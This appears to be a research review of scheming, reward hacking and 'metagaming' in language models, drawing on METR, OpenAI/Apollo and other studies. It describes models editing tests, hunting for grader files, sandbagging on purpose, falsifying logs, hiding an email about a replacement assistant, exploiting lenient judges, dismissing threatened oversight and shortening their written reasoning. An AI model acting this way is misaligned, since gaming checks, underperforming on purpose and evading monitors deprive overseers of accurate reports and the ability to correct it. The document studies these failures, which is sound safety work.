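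Training may select against schemers because they do extra reasoning. A schemer has to keep checking whether a good score still best serves its long-term goal. In training it nearly always does, so the check changes nothing, and a length penalty would discourage the model from writing it out. Redwood Research suggests that the model may gradually stop checking and come to want good scores or deployment for their own sake. Carlsmith also guessed that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs any advantage a schemer gains from having a simpler goal.

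The best-known argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas only a few goals would make a model a training saint or a reward-on-the-episode seeker. So if training picked at random among the models that score well, it would usually pick a schemer. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but notes that training doesn't pick at random. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up. If each training step could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and large training runs have far more. Overall, he estimated a roughly 25% chance that a capable, goal-directed model would do well in training in substantial part to gain power. He called the number a gut feeling, and he was assuming training on human feedback, before outcome-based training on reasoning tasks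 became standard.

Pretraining sets how likely each motivation is before reinforcement learning starts. Pretraining text describes many people who work for marks, money or promotion, or because they like the work, so a pretrained model can imitate all of these. It describes hardly anyone who cares about the discounted return on a single action. A general desire to do well on the test therefore probably starts out far more likely than a desire for that return, which gives it an advantage even if both motivations would earn the same reward.

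Developers can also shift these probabilities by training a particular character into the model before reinforcement learning begins. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that when two policies earned identical reward, the traits the model had been given beforehand largely decided which policy grew. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes using this effect to choose in advance which motivation for reward hacking will come most readily to the model. Experiments support the influence of earlier training more directly than they support the arguments from simplicity or from numbers.

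### Objections to the behavioral selection model

Selection may be weaker than the behavioral selection model assumes. That model describes the patterns that would do best, but real training can miss patterns that the language model never samples and keep ones that spread by chance. The prediction that models with different motivations behave the same in training also assumes there is one best way to behave. If two solutions earn the same reward, models with different motivations might consistently choose different ones.

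The categories may also be too neat. Carlsmith assumed that the models he discussed make plans in pursuit of objectives, but he thought their goals would probably be mixed and hard to separate from their abilities. Such a model has no single goal for training to replace, which he took as a modest reason to expect aims close to the training tasks rather than a sudden turn to long-term scheming. Mixed goals can still be dangerous, because a model that mostly wants reward but has a slight interest in long-term power could act on that interest whenever it would give up almost no reward by doing so.

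Mallen himself has since raised a more serious objection. He wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect motivations, that he wished he had made this clearer, and that this effect might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Selection explains which patterns reach deployment, but a model that reasons can then think about its own aims and act differently without any change to its weights.

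A model working on a large software project for weeks may meet situations that never came up in training. If it wants reward and none is available, it may reconsider what to pursue. Redwood Research gives two reasons to think that fitness-seeking wouldn't survive this reflection. Long-term goals give a model a reason to preserve them, while a desire for reward in the current episode doesn't. Concepts such as reward and return are also hard to apply outside training, so a model may stop relying on them when its options widen.

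A conclusion that one copy reaches can also spread if the copies share notes or a memory store, because the others may read it and adopt it. Redwood Research compares this to the spread of a stray trait through text when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself Mecha-Hitler on X. Mallen compares it to the way culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes human motivations. He expected the effect to grow as AI systems gain better memory and communication, since the models he was describing still tended to lose coherence over very long contexts.

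## Programmatic tests, reward models and language-model judges as things to pursue

A model pursuing a good verdict can only aim at what it knows about the grader. A model writing the date function could read the test script, or at least guess what it checked. It can learn much less about reward models and language-model judges, which changes what pursuing their approval could mean.

| Grader | What it computes | What a policy can find out | How it usually fails | What pursuing it would involve |
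|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test script or answer key | Whether the output passes fixed checks | Everything, if it can open the file; otherwise a guess from similar tests | Checks too little, or leaves its own files open to editing | Reading or inferring the checks and producing whatever passes |
| Reward model | A number that predicts which answer people would prefer | Only the effects of past updates, plus anything it has read about such models | Scores irrelevant features highly, especially in unfamiliar answers | Holding beliefs about the network's tastes and catering to them |
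| Language-model judge | A verdict on a response, following written instructions | The instructions, if it sees them; otherwise a guess about how a similar reader would react | Accepts what it can't check, or credits a passing mention as substance | Predicting what this reader will believe and writing for it |

### Tests the model can read or look for

A test script returns the same result for the same code every time. It is written in a language the model knows well and is often in the model's working folder. Aiming to pass it can be ordinary problem-solving, like reading the mark scheme before an exam.

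METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were cheating on its software and AI research tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, later quoted METR's account. Models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, by getting hold of the answer that checks their work, or by exploiting other loopholes. METR also varied the request to see whether asking for honest work helped. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

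| Wording of the request | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which would fit 20 attempts per wording. If so, the best wordings prevented two hacks in 20, which could easily be chance. It therefore seems unlikely that the model cheated only because nobody had told it not to. But we can't tell from the table whether the model was pursuing the score or cheating out of habit. None of the wordings changed what the script would accept, so it would have kept cheating in either case. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an informal test of five models, found, as METR did, that OpenAI's o3 was the most prone to such behaviour,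 often despite instructions, but it also found the models sensitive to the prompt.

Cheating rates also depend on how cheating is defined. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model should have understood that intent. This makes sense for someone who wants a valid test score, but it means that a rate of 80% partly reflects how clearly the test conveys that intent.

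Some of the 2026 evidence is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because the models went looking for the grader. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to reward hack about 80% of the time on tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various elaborate methods to get at the grading criteria. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR also investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model repository Hugging Face, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists two studies that found they do, except among one company's models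 (OpenAI's in one study, Anthropic's in the other), and a third that found they cheat less.

All of these are results about finished models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tried to find out what reinforcement learning contributes, and their eight settings go well beyond unit tests:

| Setting | What the model might want to satisfy | Behaviour that counts as gaming |
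|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Customers' ratings | Sharing the rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
| Data entry | A script that checks only for an answer in the right format | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | The user's opinion of it | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | A quarterly quota | Logging an invalid sale to reach it |
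| Coding (easy and hard versions) | Unit tests, one of which expects a wrong output | Passing every test, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice (two versions) | Points that the prompt announces | Choosing a wrong answer or a harmful action because it scores well |

Every model tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

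To isolate the effect of training, they compared four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the rate before training. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings, which they define to include data entry, and 43% in the others. Training therefore had its largest effect where the grader resembled the programs that had graded the models in training, but it also increased gaming of customer ratings and sales quotas.

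Part of this increase comes from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't get through a task can't cheat on it. The later models also mentioned relevant facts more often, such as that a made-up answer could still score, but the earlier ones may have registered the same facts without writing them down. The researchers had no access to the training of the leading models, so they could not determine how much of those models' gaming carries over from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from a general style of reasoning.

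Varying the amount of reasoning gives a little evidence about whether gaming is deliberate. More reasoning might let a model catch itself if gaming is a reflex, but should make it better at gaming if it does so on purpose. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level. A mixture of reflexive and deliberate gaming would produce a pattern like this.

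Instructions worked better here than in METR's test. Telling a model not to use the specific exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding settings. A developer can give such an instruction only after discovering the exploit.

### Reward models, which no policy sees

A reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose:

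P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the choices people made, by minimising −log P for each choice.

A reward model gives the policy no file to open and no instructions to read, and even its developers can't list everything it rewards. Information about a rewarded feature reaches the policy only through updates, after the policy has already produced an answer with that feature.

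Gao, Schulman and Hilton described what happens when a policy optimises hard against such a network in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

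R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain according to the stand-in, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far the policy has moved. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave higher peaks.

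This can happen even if the policy has no idea of a reward model. Rogero retells a case from OpenAI, which had built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned creatures more, OpenAI fine-tuned later models on their outputs, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively. None of this counts as pursuit by the definition taken from the lever experiments, because the models needed only to repeat what had scored well.

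To pursue high scores from a reward model, a policy would need beliefs about what the reward model scores highly. Anthropic deliberately gave a model such beliefs in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 odd biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained the model on these documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, and after that not to disclose its objective.

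The model also catered to the five remaining biases, which it had only read about. No reward had shaped that behaviour, so the model must have been acting on a general idea of giving reward models what they like. This resembles the rat that presses a lever to get food much more than the goblins do. But the researchers had supplied the beliefs and many examples of acting on them. The experiment shows that a language model can pursue a reward model's approval, but not whether ordinary training would lead one to do so.

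Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. They searched the training data, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

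### Judges that read the answer

A judge is a language model with instructions, and the policy is also a language model, often trained on much the same text. A policy can therefore predict reasonably well how a judge will score an answer, even without having been trained against that judge. Judges also let developers train on tasks with no answer key, such as medical advice, which is why their use has spread.

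Some language-model judges accept responses that contain no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed while using Qwen2.5-72B to compare each answer with a reference solution. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the kind of phrase that opens a solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

They then gave ten responses with no content to a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 66% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fewer than 1%, but o1 accepted one of the responses 11% of the time on another set of questions. Larger judges were often worse than smaller ones, and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. Training a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings brought its errors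 close to zero.

The policy probably found this weakness without reasoning about judges. Most worked solutions begin with an opening phrase, so a response that stopped there would occasionally occur by chance, and the judge's approval would then reinforce it.

Developers try to make judges stricter by giving them a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. In the data that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used, the reward is the share of the available points that the judge awards. At Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models served as a reference panel that took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned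 credit:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that all three panel members reject / points for all new credits

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, much like Gao's curve.

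The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims that the answer never quite stated, and for being on the right topic. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies exploited the weak judge to about the same degree.

A judge that applies its rubric correctly doesn't solve the problem either. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answer from the model trained with the strong medical judge to the original model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's points were for including something, so an answer could include every listed fact, add several false ones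 and still score around 0.9. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that poor answers can also get full marks when a language model writes the rubric directly from the question.

How a policy finds a judge's weaknesses is relevant to whether it pursues the judge's opinion. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and measured how long policies took to discover them. Each of the four biases added 0.5 to the judge's score for one feature of a response: certain words, self-praise, blessings or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for each bias on each of two datasets, for eight runs in all.

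In six runs the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction-following dataset, it found the favoured words at step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. This order matched how often each feature had appeared in good answers early in training. Features that tended to accompany good answers were reinforced with them, so the model produced them more often. In the other two runs the model never found the bias, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced the feature. Self-praise is a fairly obvious way to try to impress a judge, yet it came last. That looks more like reinforcement of lucky samples than a plan to please the judge, though a larger model might behave differently.

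Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a policy learns from its grader that carries over to questions it never trained on. In 814 runs, they trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5.

Little of what models learned about individual answers carried over to new questions. Models memorised wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded, but only for the questions concerned. Even graders that had the right answers improved only about one in a hundred answers to new questions. But when a grader tended to reject answers to a whole category of question, the effect carried over strongly. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave about the capitals of former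 states such as Yugoslavia. When tested on new questions after training, Llama refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had been able to name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right.

The model did not learn its judge's opinions accurately. Across four strict judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. A model that predicted the verdict on each answer would have given those answers and received the reward. Llama instead learned a crude rule about a type of question, and the rule was more extreme than the judge. The same happened with the form of an answer. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs.

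These were small models answering short questions, and nothing in the training gave them a reason to work out what was judging them. Larger reasoning models can reason explicitly about the judge, and the experiments don't show what those models would learn.

### Does each grader produce its own kind of misbehaviour?

In August 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that each training signal leads to its own type of misbehaviour, and that more of a signal leads to more of that misbehaviour.

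| Training signal | Misbehaviour Byrnes expects | An example he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating text | Any of the vices of the people in the text | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Automatic checkers | Ruthlessly satisfying the letter of the check, like a genie granting a badly worded wish | The attack on Hugging Face |
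| Approval from a language model | Lying and trickery where the judge might be fooled | Models that exaggerate their success on hard tasks |

Byrnes reasons that a programmatic test can't take its author's intent into account, so it rewards any solution that passes, including theft. A language-model judge can roughly interpret the purpose of the instructions, so it should reject absurdly literal solutions, but it can lose track of a complicated task and accept a false report. Because companies train models with both kinds of grader, he expects a model to try to work out from context which kind it faces and act accordingly. He adds that he relies on other people's accounts of the models, and that he is describing their behaviour and makes no claim about their underlying motives.

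Readers objected that the line between human and machine approval may not matter much, because companies often have people score long transcripts against a rubric, as a judge would, and a judge can be told to imitate human taste. Byrnes granted the overlap but thought that what works on people would not exactly match what works on models. Another reader pointed out that imitation doesn't explain why Bing's chatbot behaved so much worse than others of its time. Byrnes also accepted that traits can move between the rows, because a model that imitates the output of a checker-trained model can pick up its habits. The smallest increase in Nishimura-Gasparian's comparison, 32%, fits this, since it came from a pair of OLMo 3 models, the earlier of which had already learned to imitate the reasoning of two models trained with reinforcement learning.

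The strongest evidence for the scheme is the gap between the 301% and the 43% in the same study, since training mostly on automatic checkers raised gaming most where a program did the checking. The scheme fits the details less well. In data entry, gaming means making up an answer to a task that doesn't exist and presenting it as real, which is lying, even though the grader is a simple script.

The evidence from language-model judges fits it less well. Qwen2.5-72B rewarded empty answers, a very literal exploit, although better judges mostly rejected them. With a strong judge, Mahmoud's policy met the literal terms of the rubric while its answers got worse. In Wang's experiments, a biased judge rewarded self-praise, which at least resembles the flattery that Byrnes attributes to human approval. OpenAI's goblins came from a reward model but involve neither flattery nor deceit.

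Yue and Vance's experiment comes closest to a direct test, because the same starting models learned the same task from different graders. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, led to opposite faults depending on how confident it had to be to accept an answer. At its default setting, it accepted so many wrong answers that Llama never learned to say it didn't know, and Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to name capitals it knew.

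## Written reasoning about graders during training

Large reasoning models sometimes write out guesses about what will judge their work, and researchers can track those guesses through training. The fullest study is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research. It examined checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different points during its capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

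The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. For a language model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Suppose a prompt casts the model as an employee who records measurements for a regulator. The model is metagaming if it reasons about whether a language model will score its reply for honesty, but not if it reasons about whether the regulator will check the log, because the regulator is part of the story.

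Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, being tested or serving a real user, for example by following an instruction only because a monitor might catch a violation. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. For example, it might recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that the grader rewards obedience.

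### The rise from 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo published a paper on training models not to scheme. They had noticed that the released o3 occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Checkpoints showed that the share of alignment-test responses containing such remarks had risen from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities training, which included no alignment tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 1 or 2%.

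On capability tests, a set of hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses internally, the rate stayed at zero throughout, so the model had not picked up a habit of calling everything an alignment test. When OpenAI asked it afterwards to tell real transcripts from test transcripts, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. Apparently it had become more inclined to mention tests without becoming much better at recognising them.

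To measure metagaming in general, the team had another language model read each chain of thought and flag any metagaming. By this measure, metagaming increased on both the alignment tests and the engineering tasks. The increase on the engineering tasks is more relevant to the effects of outcome-based training, because those tasks look more like the work that the training rewarded.

Most of the detailed results come from five of the alignment tests. The team chose them mainly because they were easy to connect to its software, so an average over the five has no special meaning.

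| Test | Situation | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | The model answers a private survey that will decide what it may do in a later deployment, then has to give a copy to a safety board that refuses upgrades to power-seeking models | Giving the board different answers |
| Sandbagging QA | The model learns that a high score on a set of questions will have a bad consequence for it, such as losing abilities | Answering badly on purpose |
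| Impossible Coding Task | The model has to fix a software problem that has no solution | Claiming to have fixed it |
| Log Falsification | The model has a strongly worded goal and records values that exceed a limit | Recording false values |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The model plays a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or defect | Deceiving the other player to score more |

### What the increase depends on

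In Log Falsification, the share of responses with metagaming rose steadily through training while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. A model that writes more will mention everything more often, including graders, but that cannot explain the increase there.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also varied the incentive in Sandbagging QA. Both versions of the prompt told the model that it was being evaluated. In the first, scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the second, scoring below that threshold would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had something to gain by doing badly. If training had made this reasoning more common regardless of the incentive, we would expect an increase in both.

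The late checkpoint acted on some of this reasoning by searching its working environment for a grader that it assumed was there. Hobbhahn says it quite regularly looked for a file called grader.py or a function that scores submissions. These searches suggest that its reasoning about graders was more than a turn of phrase.

The rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low over this period, which suggests that training wasn't reinforcing the searching because it led to successful cheating. Policy-gradient updates steadily favour a thought only if it raises the score, so thinking about the grader must have helped in some other way, or else spread without helping. Guessing what hidden tests would check may have led the model to handle awkward inputs correctly, or the model may have cheated in ways that OpenAI's checks missed. The study didn't establish which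 of these happened.

Models that reasoned more about the grader did not always behave differently. In the survey test, the late checkpoint considered more kinds of oversight and more theories of what the test rewarded, yet it misbehaved about as often as before. In other tests, metagaming was frequent and misbehaviour rose or stayed about as high. Either the new reasoning had little influence on the answer, or the model's many theories influenced it in opposite directions.

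### From the late checkpoint to the released model

Between the late checkpoint and its release, o3 went through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report the change in metagaming for three of the tests, and the change in misbehaviour for two of them:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
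| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Log Falsification looks like a success for safety training because the model almost stopped falsifying logs and writing about graders. The best explanation would be that it had learned to care about honest records and no longer had reason to consider who was checking.

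A less reassuring explanation is that the model is still trying to satisfy the grader. Suppose the late checkpoint's reasoning ran roughly "the grader probably wants a log that looks acceptable, so I will change the numbers", and safety training then penalised the false log. The model could come to value honesty, but it could also fix its score with a smaller change, by concluding that this grader wants true numbers. It would then write an honest log for the same reason it had written a false one, to satisfy the grader. If it later stopped writing that reason down, its output would look exactly like that of an honest model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider both explanations possible and say they are still working on a way to distinguish them.

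In Sandbagging QA, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased. The released model seems to have underperformed partly because of the threatened consequences for its deployment or abilities, and the behaviour persisted when the team varied the test in many ways. In this case at least, safety training did not remove the reasoning and may have added to it.

OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase in more recent training runs. When it gave further capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, they again reasoned more about the reward process, although OpenAI has not examined this in depth. If the effect is general, a developer who adds capabilities training after safety training may bring back the reasoning about reward that safety training had reduced.

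Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Manual checks confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates can't be compared because they come from different models. Both include only cases flagged by an initial filter, so the true rates may be higher. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases.

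The low rates are not surprising, because the tests create a conflict between instructions, incentives and honesty that most people's requests don't contain. The rates are also weak evidence about o3 at the end of capabilities training, since the traffic came from newer models that had been through safety training.

### A stray field that rewards the wrong number

The alignment tests use elaborate scenarios, which makes it hard to separate a model's thoughts about the grader from its doubts about the scenario. A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a test with no scenario. The prompt asks the model for an even number but also contains a stray field showing that an odd number earns reward. The researchers counted an odd answer as gaming and compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the released o3. The late checkpoint consistently gamed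 most often across different wordings of the instructions, although the wording had a large effect on the rates.

A model might follow any conspicuous field, whatever the field means. The researchers tested this by renaming the field. The model did not follow it when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but as training went on, it increasingly followed fields called "score" or "grade". The late checkpoint was therefore responding to the idea that a higher number was good for it.

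The researchers also hid the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that uses only eight punctuation marks and is extremely hard to read. The program prints "reward = value % 2", the remainder after dividing the value by 2, so an odd number earns 1 and an even number earns 0. By the end of capabilities training, the model could decode the program entirely in its chain of thought, and it then gave the odd number. Decoding the program takes so much work that the model is unlikely to have found the hint by accident.

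To test whether the model had misunderstood what people wanted, the researchers told it, with increasing emphasis, that they did not want it to use the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still used the hint some of the time.

The next experiments added threats to the prompt. One version said that a given percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model gamed somewhat less as the percentage rose, but it still gamed when a check was almost certain. Another version said that a human would review the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions, and the late checkpoint still gamed sometimes. The model often convinced itself that the threat was not real. In one case it wrote, "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

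The threat in the prompt makes the result harder to interpret. A model that believed the threat and gamed anyway would care more about the reward than about getting caught, while one that dismissed it may care about both. The researchers warn against assuming that a model acts as though a line in its prompt is true, because the model goes back and forth over nearly every plausible reading.

In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that only a model close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would cheat so openly, because a schemer would not reveal itself for so small a gain. A member of the team replied that the late checkpoint had never had safety training, so it had little reason to think an odd number would have bad consequences for it. The team member also thought the reasoning was too convoluted to show what kind of motive the model had.

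The reader and the team member also disagreed about the released o3. The reader thought safety training had mostly taught it to leave the hint alone for the right reasons. The team member was willing to bet that o3 relied heavily on recognising an alignment test, since it wrote about this at length when it gave the even number. The team had not yet tested this by removing that reasoning and letting the model continue.

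### Later reports, including GPT-6 Astra

Other models have since produced similar writing. Højmark and colleagues list checkpoints of several leading models that, without special prompting, reasoned explicitly about what a grader would reward. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also used a detector that reads the model's activations.

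Hobbhahn thinks any developer that trains models on reinforcement learning tasks should expect the models to become aware of evaluations. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about being evaluated increasingly often during training, and ended up doing so about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. In Apollo's anti-scheming experiments, the team removed examples that mentioned evaluations from the data for an early stage of training, but such mentions still increased during the next stage.

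According to Hobbhahn, however, evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment training, while in the o3 run it seems to have come from capabilities training. Only the o3 run is evidence about training that rewards solving tasks. A model trained on alignment tests could learn to recognise them simply through practice.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, shows more verbalised metagaming than in GPT-5.5 on both evaluation and training tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Apollo saw Sol mention being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. These findings can both be true, because a model can think about hidden tests without remarking that it is in an evaluation, and the two organisations used different tests. METR (2026)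 evaluated Sol with access to its raw chain of thought and found that its main measurement depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most recent figures. Apollo found that Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at very high effort. Apollo did not have access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5. That lack of access is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that Sol mentioned tests less often.

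OpenAI also ran Astra on 54,218 of its own past coding tasks. Astra wrote a new last turn for each conversation, while a language model imitated the responses of the software tools. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these attempts and Sol in 2.8%. In the original conversations, which were written by a mixture of models, the rate was 0.76%. Some of Astra's suspicion may have been justified. When a judge model had to pick the real conversation out of a pair, it chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, close to but below the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

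A model's good behaviour is harder to interpret when it is often aware of being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often wrote that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days. In the coding simulation, Astra had about 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had mentioned an evaluation, so the awareness Astra expressed does not account for the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

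The card reports that verbalised metagaming increased slightly as Astra's training progressed, varying by dataset, as with Sol. This increase looks smaller than the change in o3, but OpenAI cautions that the values may not be comparable with those in earlier reports. Metagaming was much more common in ExploitGym Honeypot, a test that offers a cyber agent an unauthorised shortcut to the answer, than in the coding simulation. Most of Astra's metagaming on this test seemed to be about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how OpenAI had built the trap.

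The card also gives a reason to distrust low rates in future. Astra's chains of thought are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. Astra can also do much harder tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Guessing what a grader rewards takes far less thought than a difficult proof, so it may be one of the first things a capable model stops writing down.

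### Where the story ends

Whether reasoning counts as metagaming depends on what belongs to the scenario, and people can disagree about that. OpenAI excludes cases in which the scenario itself supplies all the available information about feedback. In Sandbagging QA, the prompt mentions an evaluation and a threshold, so thinking about the threshold is part of the task, but wondering whether the evaluators are secretly measuring deliberate failure would be metagaming.

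Reasoning about graders is harder to classify in coding tasks. In an example Schoen and Nitishinskaya give from the Impossible Coding Task, the model writes about hidden tests that might run after it submits its answer, and then about whether those tests would expose its way around the requirements. The second part is clearly a concern, but the first is ordinary engineering, because programmers routinely expect tests they have not seen. A monitor that counts every mention of hidden tests will find more metagaming in coding than one that counts only attempts to get past them.

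The toy environment has a different problem. Its stray field is in the prompt, so by a strict reading a model that follows the field is using information the task supplied. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a reward-seeker need not metagame if everything it believes about the grader comes from the prompt. They also note that a model may metagame at length and then ignore what the grader rewards, or even act against it. The rate of metagaming therefore does not measure the rate of reward-seeking.

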